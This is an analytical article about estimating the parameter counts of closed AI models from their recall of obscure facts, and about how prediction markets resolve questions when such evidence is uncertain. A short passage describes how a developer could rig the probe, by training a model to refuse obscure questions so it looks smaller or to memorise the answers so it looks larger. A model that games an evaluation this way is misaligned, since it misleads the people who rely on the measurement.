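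Their figure of 1.5 trillion is also outside Li's 90% interval. Such an interval measures how far models scatter around one line. It doesn't account for the possibility that a different scoring rule would have produced a different line.

The corrections changed the estimates for mid-sized models much less. The table compares the two sets of estimates, in billions of parameters, for four models of known size and for GPT-5.5.

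| Model | Actual size | April estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 | 34 | 23 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | 9,659 | 1,458 |

For the first three, the estimates changed by a factor of 1.5 or less, and the April version was closer for two of them. Kimi K2.5 was one of the landmarks, which inflates its score because tier 5 contains only questions it answered correctly.

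### Li's reply and revision

Li replied that the criticisms were fair. He had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and nobody had reviewed them before he posted them. He then recalculated the estimates with different penalties, with and without the floor, and using either all open models or only mixture-of-experts models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and that he should have published a range.

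Li's revised paper drops the penalty, so a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero. No tier can then have a negative score, so the floor has no effect. A small penalty would fit the open models slightly better, with an R² of 0.936 instead of 0.910. Li rejects it because the penalty and the floor together give an analyst two ways to push the estimates up or down. That seems the right choice for a measuring instrument, even with a slightly worse fit.

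The new line uses 93 open models:

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242$$

GPT-5.5 now scores 0.826, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li also removed 89 doubtful questions. In his earlier reply, scoring without a penalty gave 7.6 trillion, so the cleaner questions and updated set of models seem to account for a drop of more than a third by themselves.

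| Version | GPT-5.5 (trillions) | Claude Opus 4.7 (trillions) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April 2026 | 9.7 | 4.0 | Factor of 3.0 |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | 1.5 | 1.1 | Factor of 5.7 |
| Li, revised | 4.7 | 0.54 | Factor of 3.2 |

The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is about midway between the other two on a logarithmic scale, but the one for Claude Opus 4.7 is the lowest of the three, probably because Claude models often refuse to answer when they are unsure and the revised scoring treats a refusal as ignorance. With a penalty of 2 points for each wrong answer, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which nearly always guesses, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion, reversing the order of the two models.

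Refusals can change an estimate far more than the stated interval allows. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6%, which the revised formula converts to about 1.1 trillion parameters. Its successor, Sonnet 4, scores 51.1%, which converts to about 49 billion. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refuses 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refuses 85%. Anthropic may have made the model smaller, but the higher refusal rate probably accounts for most of the 22-fold difference. Li treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

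Anyone using the method has to specify the version. The README in the project's code repository, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), gives a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218. With those numbers, GPT-5.5's score of 0.826 corresponds to about 12 trillion parameters instead of 4.7 trillion. The README's sample output lists GPT-4.1 at 400 billion, less than a fifth of the figure in the revised paper.

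### Why the replicators still think the idea is sound

Benjamin and Lawrence criticized the estimates for the largest private models, but found that the underlying relationship between score and size was sound. Among open models, scores rose by about 0.15 for every tenfold increase in size in each reasonable subset they tried, including small, large, dense and mixture-of-experts models taken separately. They also confirmed that scores track total parameters more closely than active ones, although they thought Li had overstated the difference.

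The relationship also seems stable over time. Under the densing law, one estimate of general progress, the size needed for a given ability halves about every 3.5 months. If that applied to obscure facts, a line fitted to last year's models would overestimate the size of this year's by a factor of about 11. In Li's data, models of the same size performed about equally well on obscure facts regardless of release date. The fitted change was −0.001 a month, while the densing law would predict +0.0117. The change stayed close to zero when the replicators repeated the test allowing for differences between developers and between model families.

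Ordinary benchmarks are poor evidence of a model's size. Li finds that, for open models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rise by about two points a month. Across open models, size explains 52% of the variation in GPQA scores, compared with 90% of the variation in the same models' knowledge scores. A private model that does well on GPQA may therefore be large or just recent.

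### Beyond the largest open model

Estimates are least reliable above about a trillion parameters, because almost no open models of that size exist for comparison. Li counts DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, and two versions of Kimi, at about 1 trillion each. These models don't constrain the fitted line well. The April version of the paper overestimated the size of Kimi K2.5 by a factor of 3, and the revised version reports an estimate about ten times too small for DeepSeek V4 Pro when it answers without reasoning first.

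The hardest questions, in tier 6, add to the problem. In the April data, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.0% on tier 6 and GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%. Nearly all the open models scored about zero, so their results can't be used to estimate how fast tier 6 scores rise with size. GPT-5.5's tier 6 score still added 0.055 to its average, which multiplied its estimated size by 2.4. Without it, the April estimate would have been about 4 trillion parameters.

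A company could also have a better collection of obscure text than any open developer. Its model would then contain more knowledge than an open model of the same size, so the line would overestimate its parameter count.

This is a minor worry for the HRM market. Li's 93 models include many on either side of 100 billion parameters, so an estimate near Jasonb's limit doesn't require extrapolation. The bigger risk is that the private model is unusual, as Nemotron-70B and Llama 4 Scout were.

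### A new architecture, or little factual text

The line describes the models Li tested, and nobody has published a test of whether HRMs fit it. There is some reason to expect they would, because facts take up space in the weights and using the same weights four times adds none. The developers of Ouro, the looping transformer, trained small models on invented facts and found that they stored about two bits per parameter with or without the loop. If the same is true of HRMs, an estimate based on a probe would not count repeated use of the weights as extra size, as an estimate based on speed does.

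But even small differences in storage affect the estimate. Li finds that a mixture of experts scores two to four points higher than a dense model of the same total size, which raises the size estimate on the revised line by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. If an HRM differed from transformers by about as much, its size estimate would be off by a similar factor.

Training data is a more serious problem. A model learns a rare fact only if its training text states that fact often enough, and most of the comparison models were trained on huge amounts of web text. HRM-Text was trained on 60 billion tokens, largely tasks with short answers. A private model trained that way could have 300 billion parameters and still score like a much smaller one, because its training text rarely included facts such as a town's founding year.

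Testing the revised line on HRM-Text would be cheap. Pine AI puts the cost of running all 1,400 questions on a paid service at between $0.10 and $3 per model. The line predicts a score of about 24% for a model of HRM-Text's size. If HRM-Text scored five points lower, the line would underestimate its size by a factor of 2, and would probably also underestimate the size of larger HRMs with similar training.

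These errors mostly go in the wrong direction for checking Jasonb's condition, which needs a maximum size, because the facts a model can recall only set a minimum. A private HRM that answered most of the tier 5 questions would very likely have over 100 billion parameters. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model is small, because the model might have been trained on little text or refused many questions. Its developer could also train it to refuse obscure questions to make it look smaller. Pine AI's repository includes an analysis of how easily a developer can manipulate the estimate, and a second version of the method that holds back some questions and gives a range to allow for refusals.

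A developer could also easily cheat by having a model memorize the answers, which would make it look larger than it is. At nine bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions total 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters could hold. The test works only while the questions are a fair sample of the model's training data.

Generation speed can put a maximum on the parameter count, which the model's knowledge can't, at least for an HRM without experts. In the earlier example, eight H100 chips producing 100 tokens per second can read at most 268 billion one-byte weights per token. If the model uses each weight four times per token, as HRM-Text does, it has at most 67 billion parameters. Storing each weight in half a byte would double that maximum to 134 billion. An outsider would therefore have to know the weights' precision, the schedule, the number of chips and that no smaller model was drafting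 tokens.

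## Resolving the question when the size is uncertain

Suppose outside analysts estimate that a private HRM has 60 billion parameters, but warn that their estimate could be off by a factor of 3. Jasonb would have to decide whether that is enough for a YES. The answer depends on the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be) and the default rule (how the question resolves if the evidence is too weak). Jasonb's original description specified neither, and traders soon asked about it.

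### From solid evidence to the best available estimate

Jasonb first required "solid evidence" that the model was under the limit, and planned to delay the resolution if there was a good chance that things would become clearer. On Manifold, the trader CalebParikh then asked whether a low-confidence estimate from Epoch AI would count as solid. Jasonb replied that it depended on how likely clearer information was and how long it would take to arrive, but that they would count such an estimate "if that was as good an estimate as we were going to get".

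That is a much lower standard, because the best available estimate could still be off by a factor of ten. Jasonb also offered to commit to a maximum delay if traders would find that helpful, and suggested "Maybe 1 month?"

Manifold adds AI-written summaries of creators' comments to a market's description. The summary of this reply turned the suggestion into a rule that Jasonb could delay for at most one month and would treat the best available estimate as sufficient if clearer information was unlikely to emerge. The summary of the earlier reply, which required solid evidence, was still just above it in October 2025. A trader could reasonably have expected a weak estimate to lead to NO or YES, depending on which summary they relied on. Manifold's moderators leave defensible decisions alone, so they would probably have let either result stand.

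One month is also short, because Hotz gave his figure for GPT-4's size about three months after its release. "Best available" also doesn't specify which estimate to use when estimates conflict. For an HRM, an estimate based on speed could be four times one based on factual knowledge, and Jasonb would have had to pick one.

### Other rules for weak evidence

The creator of the Manifold market on whether GPT-5 has over 1 trillion parameters accepts only official sources: OpenAI and Microsoft, their current and former executives, and current or former employees who worked directly on GPT-5. A journalist's report counts if the information clearly comes from one of these sources and isn't a rumour. Under the same rule, the statements about GPT-4 by Hotz, Chintala and Nvidia's Huang would not count, because none of them spoke for OpenAI or Microsoft or had worked on the model there.

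This rule makes a wrong resolution unlikely, but resolving the question can take years. The creator plans to leave the market open until 2030 if necessary, because OpenAI had already refused to share GPT-4's architectural details. The description doesn't say what happens if there is still no figure by then, although one of the creator's comments suggests an N/A resolution.

The Manifold market on whether transformers will make up 75% of the leading system's parameters has a stricter default. It resolves NO for leaked systems whose parameter count nobody can establish, with the "burden of proof on 'Yes'". This guarantees a result, but the creator doesn't define "establish", so resolvers might disagree about whether a careful outside estimate is enough or they need the weights themselves.

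Metaculus accepts questions with a high burden of proof if there is a clear way for them to resolve either YES or NO. It warns against questions that can realistically only resolve YES or be annulled. An HRM question would have this fault if it resolved YES when a developer confirmed a small size and was annulled otherwise. Forecasters could safely enter 99%, because the site would score them only if the question resolved YES.

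Metaculus resolved two questions about the size of GPT-4 as Ambiguous. One was RyanBeck's (2022) *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*. It closed on 1 January 2025 with 70 forecasters and a community prediction of 1,765 billion, almost exactly the leaked figure, and was resolved sixteen days later. The other, Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)*, had 110 forecasters and a median of about 3,600 billion.

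Voiding these questions meant that nobody was scored against a number that might be wrong. But if the leak was right, forecasters who had recognised it as reliable got no credit. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the available material doesn't give the answer, as was the case here.

A resolver can also state how confident they must be before resolving the question. Manifold's *Is code-davinci-002 just the largest non-GPT-4 model* asked whether an OpenAI model for writing code was one of the smaller models that OpenAI had trained to predict GPT-4's performance. The creator promised to resolve it once they were more than 90% confident, but set no deadline and no default resolution.

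The creator then became inactive, so the 90% threshold, which measured the creator's confidence, was no longer any help. One trader posted an analysis, apparently written by a chatbot, concluding that YES was reasonable, while someone argued in another comment that the computing power involved didn't fit. A user called Stralor announced an N/A resolution because the criteria were subjective and working out the answer didn't seem worth the effort.

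To compare the rules, suppose a company releases a private HRM just before the deadline. It clearly meets the architecture and benchmark conditions. The only evidence of its size is the estimate of 60 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 20 to 180 billion. Four months after the deadline, an engineer who worked on the model says publicly that it has 70 billion.

| Rule | One month after the deadline | After the engineer's statement |
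|---|---|---|
| Best available estimate | YES | YES |
| Official source only | Still open | YES |
| Unproven means NO | NO, if the estimate isn't enough proof | NO, unless someone reopens the question |
| Void if the size is unclear | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, unless someone reopens the question |
| More than 90% confidence, no default | Still open | YES |

If the engineer had instead given a figure of 130 billion, the best-estimate rule would have led to the wrong answer, while the rule that an unproven claim resolves to NO would have led to the right one.

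### What an estimate of 60 billion proves

The chance that the model is under the limit depends on the size of the error. Assume that the error is log-normal, so an estimate is as likely to be twice the true size as half of it. Also assume no prior, meaning that before seeing the estimate the resolver has no reason to favour any size, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a limit $L$, an estimate $E$ and a 90% interval that extends a factor of $f$ each way, the probability that the true size $N$ is under the limit is

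$$P(N < L) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(L/E)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln f}{1.645}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.645 appears because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. With an estimate of 60 billion and a limit of 100 billion, ln(*L*/*E*) is 0.511. If *f* is 3, as in Li's April paper, σ is 0.668. The limit is then 0.76 standard deviations above the estimate, and the probability is about 78%. If *f* is 5.7, as in Benjamin and Lawrence's replication, the probability falls to about 69%.

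The same formula gives the largest estimate that would satisfy each standard of proof, in billions of parameters.

| Required confidence | Interval of a factor of 3 | Interval of a factor of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 64 | 49 |
| 90% | 42 | 26 |
| 95% | 33 | 18 |

At 90% confidence, a limit of 100 billion parameters is in practice a limit of 42 or 26 billion for private models. A 60-billion-parameter model would therefore pass only if its developer published the weights.

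More evidence helps if it is independent. If each estimate is 60 billion with an interval of a factor of 3, a second independent estimate raises the probability from 78% to 86%, and a third raises it to 91%. But estimates often share errors, so three analysts who ran the same set of factual questions would not have independent estimates.

The resolver also has to interpret vague statements about error, such as Erdil's warning that his estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. If a factor of two is the 90% interval, an estimate of 60 billion parameters gives an 89% chance of being under the limit. If it is one standard deviation, which is closer to the usual meaning of "easily", the chance is 77%.

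For a private HRM, even these figures may be too high, because a test of factual knowledge can make a large model look small. However, every HRM published so far has had far fewer than 100 billion parameters, which is a reason to start by expecting the same of the next one.

A high standard of proof can produce more mistakes than the best-estimate rule. Among 100 models with this estimate and an interval of a factor of 3, about 78 would be under the limit. The best-estimate rule would resolve all 100 YES, making about 22 errors. A 90% standard with NO as the default would resolve them all NO, making about 78. That might be acceptable if a false YES were much worse than a false NO, but nothing in Jasonb's market suggests that it is.

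### Who decides, and how traders can object

On Manifold, the market's creator is the first to handle a disagreement. In *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. Moderators may treat a creator as inactive after two weeks without trading, commenting or opening a market. If an inactive creator's criteria are unclear, moderators first try to reach the creator and may wait a couple of months. If that fails, three moderators can resolve the market if they all agree. Otherwise it resolves as N/A.

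This procedure may eventually decide the Manifold market *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4*, which had 109 traders and a price of 28% in March 2026. Resolving the market requires comparing two numbers that OpenAI keeps secret, and its one-line description has no rule on evidence. The market's creator has deleted their account. One trader asked if they were right to assume the market would never resolve, and another answered that details might leak or someone might estimate the size.

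On Metaculus, forecasters can object by tagging the administrators in a comment. Administrators may clarify an open question, but they try not to change its meaning after people have forecast. They can also correct a resolution that was wrong when they made it. Metaculus requires stronger evidence if someone raises a problem with the criteria only after the question has closed. A forecaster who notices that a question doesn't specify what evidence counts therefore has good reason to say so early, as CalebParikh did on Manifold.

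Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more named people with authority to decide the resolution, for questions it considers potentially among the most important 1% on the site. The HRM question seems too minor to qualify, but a question about the first dangerous AI of some kind might qualify.

Polymarket lets anyone propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, it stands. A challenger posts an equal bond, which starts a second round. If someone challenges the second proposal too, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on the outcome after a debate of one or two days. The process takes four to six days in total. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA*, voters can choose Yes, No, Too Early, or Unknown, which is a 50-50 result.

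Voters who end up in the minority lose some of their cryptocurrency to the majority. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, explains that this usually works because each voter wants to vote with the majority, and the true answer is the obvious one to expect others to choose. But the column describes one case in which it failed. Traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States pushed for a YES while Polymarket's employees were away. With two minutes left to vote, an employee posted that the answer should be NO, but it was too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its opinion to match the vote, which finished at 99% YES.

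Voters may also have money at stake. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that found some UMA holders had positions in the markets they were judging. According to The Defiant, the Journal also found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put total trading on disputed Polymarket events at about $972 million.

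Kalshi, a real-money exchange regulated in the United States, normally has its own staff decide how a market resolves. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains that a committee of Kalshi's board, the Outcome Review Committee, can make binding decisions on disputed markets. Kalshi can also settle an unresolvable market at its last traded price. Traders cannot appeal to an independent body.

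Kalshi settled a market on Iran at a last traded price after the person it concerned died. The market had about $21.7 million in trading volume, and many traders objected. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes the rule change that followed in March 2026, which lets the committee set a fair value in such cases if necessary.

### The mathematics medal

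The International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition, shows how evidence rules can change the way an AI question resolves. In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, earning unofficial gold medals, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved YES for that competition.

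Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* gives the terms of a similar Polymarket question on whether an AI would win a gold medal. The terms named two prize projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad, as the resolution source, and the companies' announcements came from neither. Late trades put the price of NO at 99.9 cents, so traders evidently expected the source rule to matter more than the announcements.

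Traders had already argued about evidence under another market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which ran to the end of 2025. One pointed out that solutions to the Olympiad's problems appear online the day after the competition, so any model could have seen them by December. The result would then depend on whether two people considered the test fair, and the trader thought no one could be more than 80% confident about that. Others asked whether the AI had to receive the problems and write its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check.

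Manifold had also opened and then closed a sweepstakes version of this market, in which traders could win prizes. When someone asked why it was closed, the answer on Manifold was that the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market". That version resolved as N/A in December 2024, seven months before the event.

Manifold's competing question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, avoided much of the trouble. It required the AI to solve the 2025 problems under the students' time limits, allowed both ordinary and formal language, and counted only results that reliable publications reported within a month of the competition. An HRM question could similarly name the kinds of source that count and set a deadline for evidence.

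That date should be separate from the deadline for the event. In 2026, Polymarket traders disputed whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. According to a trader quoted by Coinspeaker, the company sold on 26 May but reported the sale only later. Traders challenged two proposed outcomes, which sent the question to UMA holders. A private HRM could cause the same dispute if its developer released it in January and disclosed its size in March.

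### Fixed rules or a trusted judge

A fixed rule lets traders work out in advance what will count. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend criteria that leave little room for discretion, with fall-back criteria in case a source disappears. They also suggest checking whether a clairvoyant could say how the question will resolve. The HRM market fails this test when the weights are private, because a clairvoyant who knew that the model had 60 billion parameters would still need to know what Jasonb would accept as evidence.

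But a fixed rule can produce a result known to be wrong. *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a Kalshi market on how many people watched the Oscars. The New York Times published a viewing figure minutes after the ceremony and a higher, correct one the next day. Kalshi decided that the first article met its criteria and kept that result. A question about model size that used the first published estimate would have the same problem. For example, Li's first figure for GPT-5.5 was about twice his revised one.

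Relying on a single source is also risky. A Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the question resolved, the Institute's map was changed to show the town as captured, and the market resolved YES. The Institute later said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member. If an HRM question relied only on one research group's estimate, anyone who could influence that group could decide the outcome.

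A judge can disregard an obvious error and weigh conflicting estimates, but traders then have to forecast the judge's decision as well as the event. In a LessWrong discussion, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a member of Manifold's team defended letting creators decide and was not yet convinced that the ambiguity was a big enough problem to justify redesigning the site. One commenter agreed that ambiguity was bad and thought most Manifold markets were probably too imprecise.

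Professional operators can disagree too. In *It's Not on the House*, the law firm Steptoe discusses an event that Kalshi and Polymarket resolved differently, and notes that one operator may see enough evidence to pay out where another sees ambiguity.

Voiding the question gives traders a bad incentive. A commenter under Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A* described a trader who notices an ambiguity and, instead of asking about it, bets on whichever side pays more, then demands an N/A if the creator rules against them. If that trader buys YES at 0.10, they gain 0.90 when the creator rules for them and get their 0.10 back when the demand succeeds, so they risk very little.

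In the same discussion on Manifold, the user dreev argued that "we don't know" is different from N/A, and that the market should resolve to a fair probability. Manifold allows this, but recommends a full YES or NO unless there is a good reason not to. For the invented HRM, with an interval of a factor of 3, each YES share would pay Ṁ0.78. Over 100 such cases, YES holders would receive the same total as if someone had found out the true size each time and 78 of the cases had resolved YES, which is true of no other rule for weak evidence.

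The difficulty is choosing the probability. Dreev suggested starting from the market price, but noted that traders could manipulate it. Someone could buy YES shortly before the resolution to raise the payout on shares they already held, which would be cheap in a small market. Dreev's solution was a panel of moderators who start from the market price but can choose another figure if they consider it fairer. That seems better than relying on one person or on a vote by people who may own shares.

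Language models could do some of this work. Wen and colleagues have tested whether models with web access can match the quality of UMA's decisions. But giving an AI system control over the resolution has risks. A commenter on Manifold's market about GPT-5's size said they had to reopen it after GPT-5 resolved it by mistake while trying to resolve another market.

### Wording the evidence clause

A fixed rule works well when someone has published the weights or given an official figure, and a panel works better when there are only estimates. For a new HRM question on Manifold, the evidence clause could combine them:

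If the weights are public, the resolver counts them. If they are private, the resolver accepts a figure from the developer, or from a named current or former employee who worked on the model, unless published evidence makes that figure implausible. If there is no acceptable figure three months after the deadline, a panel of three people decides. The creator names the panel and two substitutes before trading starts, and none of them may trade in the market. Each member considers all the published estimates, then gives a probability that the model has fewer than 100 billion parameters and explains it in writing. The model meets the size condition if the median probability is 90% or more, and fails it if the median is 10% or less. If the median is in between and the model meets every other condition, the market resolves to the median. Evidence published after the three months does not change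 the result.

The deadline for submitting evidence on the architecture and benchmarks is still one month after the question's deadline. The longer period for evidence on size allows time for a leak, which took about three months for GPT-4, and for other researchers to check any new estimate. Taking the median prevents one panel member with an extreme view from determining the payout.

The clause needs to change for Metaculus, where a yes-or-no question can't resolve to a probability. The question could instead resolve YES if the panel's median estimate is above 50%. Metaculus' administrators or a Resolution Council could serve as the panel.

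On Manifold, the three members might give the invented HRM probabilities of 78%, 69% and 60%. The lowest would come from a member who thinks knowledge tests underestimate the size of HRMs. Each YES share would then pay Ṁ0.69. The engineer's statement that the model has 70 billion parameters would come a month too late to raise the payout to Ṁ1.

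## Putting a probability on the whole question

The panel's median of 69% for the invented HRM covers only its size. When Jasonb's market opened in August 2025, nobody had released an HRM language model of any size, so a forecaster needed a probability for every condition. One way to get the overall figure is to multiply conditional probabilities and add the chance of a mistake:

$$P(\text{YES}) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R)\,P(B \mid RA)\,P(S \mid RAB)\,P(E \mid RABS) + P(\text{mistaken YES})$$

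Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The values below are illustrative guesses for early August 2025.

- *R*, someone releases an HRM language model by the deadline: 0.5. The design's inventors had a reason to try, but only six months.
- *A*, the resolver accepts it as primarily an HRM: 0.8. A developer might add a small HRM to a large transformer and advertise the result as an HRM.
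- *B*, it beats GPT-4 on at least half of the shared tests: 0.1.
- *S*, it has fewer than 100 billion parameters: 0.95. Few developers would make their first HRM language model larger than that.
- *E*, the resolver accepts the evidence of its size: 0.9. Jasonb was willing to use the best available estimate.

The product is 0.034, or about 3%.

The 0.1 for parity needs the most justification. A commenter on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* thought that open transformers with about 70 billion parameters, such as Qwen 2.5, were already roughly as good as the original GPT-4. A model of the permitted size could therefore match GPT-4's scores. But someone would have had to train an HRM perhaps a thousand times larger than the puzzle solver, on far more data, within months. Another commenter had yet to see any of the promising new architectures outperform even a 345-million-parameter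 GPT-2 at equal size.

A resolver could mistakenly resolve the market YES by accepting a wrong size estimate or clicking the wrong button. If that happens once in 200 markets, it adds half a percentage point and brings the total probability of a YES resolution to about 4%. Half a point would hardly matter for an event with a 50% chance, but here it is about an eighth of the total.

The last recorded price on Manifold was 9%. To get 9% from the product alone without changing the other estimates, a forecaster would have to raise the chance of parity from 0.1 to 0.26. If parity stayed at 0.1, the product would be only 10% even if every other condition were certain.

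That price also dates from 14 October, when less than four months remained. If a release was equally likely on any day, a 50% chance over six months falls to 34% over the time left on that date, which lowers the product to 2.3%. At the end of November, Fortune was still describing the 27-million-parameter prototype's results on puzzles. With two months left, the same calculation gives 1.5%.

### Which condition matters most

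Halving any of the five factors halves the product, so the most important factor is the one reasonable people could disagree about most. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Condition | Central value | Plausible range | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in time | 0.5 | 0.25–0.75 | 1.7–5.1% |
| Architecture accepted | 0.8 | 0.6–0.95 | 2.6–4.1% |
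| Parity with GPT-4 | 0.1 | 0.02–0.3 | 0.7–10.3% |
| Size under the limit | 0.95 | 0.85–1 | 3.1–3.6% |
| Evidence of size accepted | 0.9 | 0.7–1 | 2.7–3.8% |

Parity matters far more than any other factor, yet the traders who questioned Jasonb about the criteria asked mostly about evidence of size. Removing all doubt about the size and the evidence for it would have raised the product by only 0.6 percentage points.

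Their questions would have mattered more if a company had later released a private HRM that clearly beat GPT-4. That would have settled the first three conditions, and the price would have depended entirely on the last two.

### Why the conditions depend on one another

A small start-up usually gains from publishing its weights, because that attracts attention and lets others check its claims. Publishing also reveals the model's size, but a start-up can rarely afford the training needed to match GPT-4. A large laboratory can afford the training but may hide the size, and it would probably combine HRM with other components, making the architecture hard to classify.

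The next table splits the illustrative numbers between these two kinds of developer.

| | Start-up | Large laboratory | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in time | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Architecture accepted | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Parity with GPT-4 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Size under the limit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Evidence of size accepted | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 1.8% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

The large laboratory accounts for a fifth of the releases but nearly half of the chance of YES.

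Treating the conditions as independent would make the estimate about two-thirds too high, because the developers most likely to reach parity are also the most likely to fail the other conditions. Among all releases in the table, 80% have an acceptable architecture, 15% reach parity, 98% are under the limit and 96% have acceptable evidence of size. Multiplying these rates by the 0.5 probability of a release gives 5.6%.

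HRM-Text fits the start-up column. Sapient Intelligence published its weights, but the model fell well short of GPT-4.

The split also shows that a stricter standard of proof would have affected only the large laboratory. If Jasonb had required an official figure and treated anything unproven as NO, the laboratory's chance of satisfying the last condition might have been 0.3 instead of 0.8, and the total would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.4%.

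### How the default rule changes the price

The default rule can matter much more for a question about a private model that already exists. Suppose a claim about the model's size is 95% likely to be true, and there is a 30% chance that an official source will ever settle it, whether or not the claim is true.

If an unproven claim resolves to NO, a YES share pays only when the claim is true and the source confirms it. Its fair price is 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.29.

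If the site refunds all trades when the claim stays unproven, only the cases that an official source settles affect a trader's profit. Let *c* be the chance of a settlement, *t* the chance that the claim is true and *p* the price. The expected gain from buying a YES share is

$$c\,t\,(1-p) - c\,(1-t)\,p = c\,(t-p)$$

This is zero when *p* equals *t*, so the fair price is 0.95. The same belief about the model gives a price of 0.29 or 0.95, depending on the default rule.

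Under a refund rule, the factor *c* also shrinks the reward for correcting a wrong price. A trader who is sure that 95% is correct and sees a price of 0.93 can expect to gain only 0.006 mana per share.

The result also assumes that disclosure does not depend on whether the claim is true. If the developer would confirm a true claim 30% of the time but admit to a false one only 10% of the time, the fair price with refunds rises to 0.98. If those percentages are reversed, it falls to 0.86. The fair price with refunds is therefore the probability that the claim is true *given* that an official source settles it.

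The Manifold market on whether GPT-5 has over 1 trillion parameters requires official confirmation, and its price was 93% in May 2026. If traders had expected it to resolve NO without confirmation, that price would have implied at least a 93% chance that OpenAI would disclose the size, though it has never disclosed GPT-4's. Traders evidently expected the market to resolve N/A in that case, as its creator had suggested. The 93% is therefore best read as the probability that GPT-5 has over 1 trillion parameters if its size is ever disclosed, and the market could easily end without a YES.

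The creator never wrote a firm rule for missing information, so some risk of a NO remains. If *w* is the chance that an unconfirmed claim resolves NO instead of N/A, the fair price becomes

$$p = \frac{c\,t}{c + (1-c)\,w}$$

With *c* at 0.3, even traders certain that GPT-5 exceeds the threshold would pay 0.93 only if they put *w* at about 3% or less. That seems too confident for a market that may stay open until 2030 and depends on one person's remark in the comments. Manifold's loans don't protect YES holders from a NO resolution, although the creator argued that traders need not worry about the wait because the loans make all markets longer than a month equivalent in time value.

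Refunds affect other architecture questions too. On 23 February 2026, a Manifold market gave a 44% probability that the first AGI will be a transformer, but it resolves N/A and refunds traders if no AGI arrives by 2049. The 44% is therefore conditional on AGI arriving by 2049, possibly long after 2027.

### Different prices for nearly the same event

Manifold and Metaculus forecasts differ widely on the subject of Frankle and Rush's bet, whether a transformer-like model will still lead on 1 January 2027. In August 2025, Manifold traders put the probability at 56%, while Metaculus forecasters gave 92% for their version. The table also gives later values and an earlier pair of questions about the end of 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* and Manifold's market on whether transformers would still lead by 2026.

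| Event | Manifold | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers lead at the end of 2025, a year ahead | 68% (December 2024) | 87% (January 2025) |
| Same event, near the deadline | 97% (December 2025) | 94% (November 2025) |
| Transformers lead on 1 January 2027 | 56% (August 2025) | 92% (August 2025) |
| Same event, later | 64% (April 2026) | 98% (October 2025) |

Wording doesn't easily explain why Manifold's price is lower. Manifold copied the bet's phrase "transformer-like", which should make a YES easier than Metaculus' "transformer models". Traders might still fear that Frankle and Rush would refuse to count a hybrid. But for that fear to explain the whole gap, someone who gave transformer-like models a 98% chance of leading would have to expect a NO in about a third of the cases where those models led. The earlier pair is also evidence against this explanation, because Manifold's criteria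 were clearer there and close calls resolved YES, yet its price was still 19 points below Metaculus a year before the deadline.

Reluctance to tie up mana explains little here. A trader who put the probability at 98% could expect a 53% return in less than nine months by buying YES at 0.64 in April 2026. In the HRM market, a trader who bought NO to move the price from 9% to 3% could expect a return of less than 7%.

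Play money can't be the whole explanation either, since Metaculus forecasters don't stake money. Manifold also used play money on the earlier question, and it reached 97% as the deadline approached.

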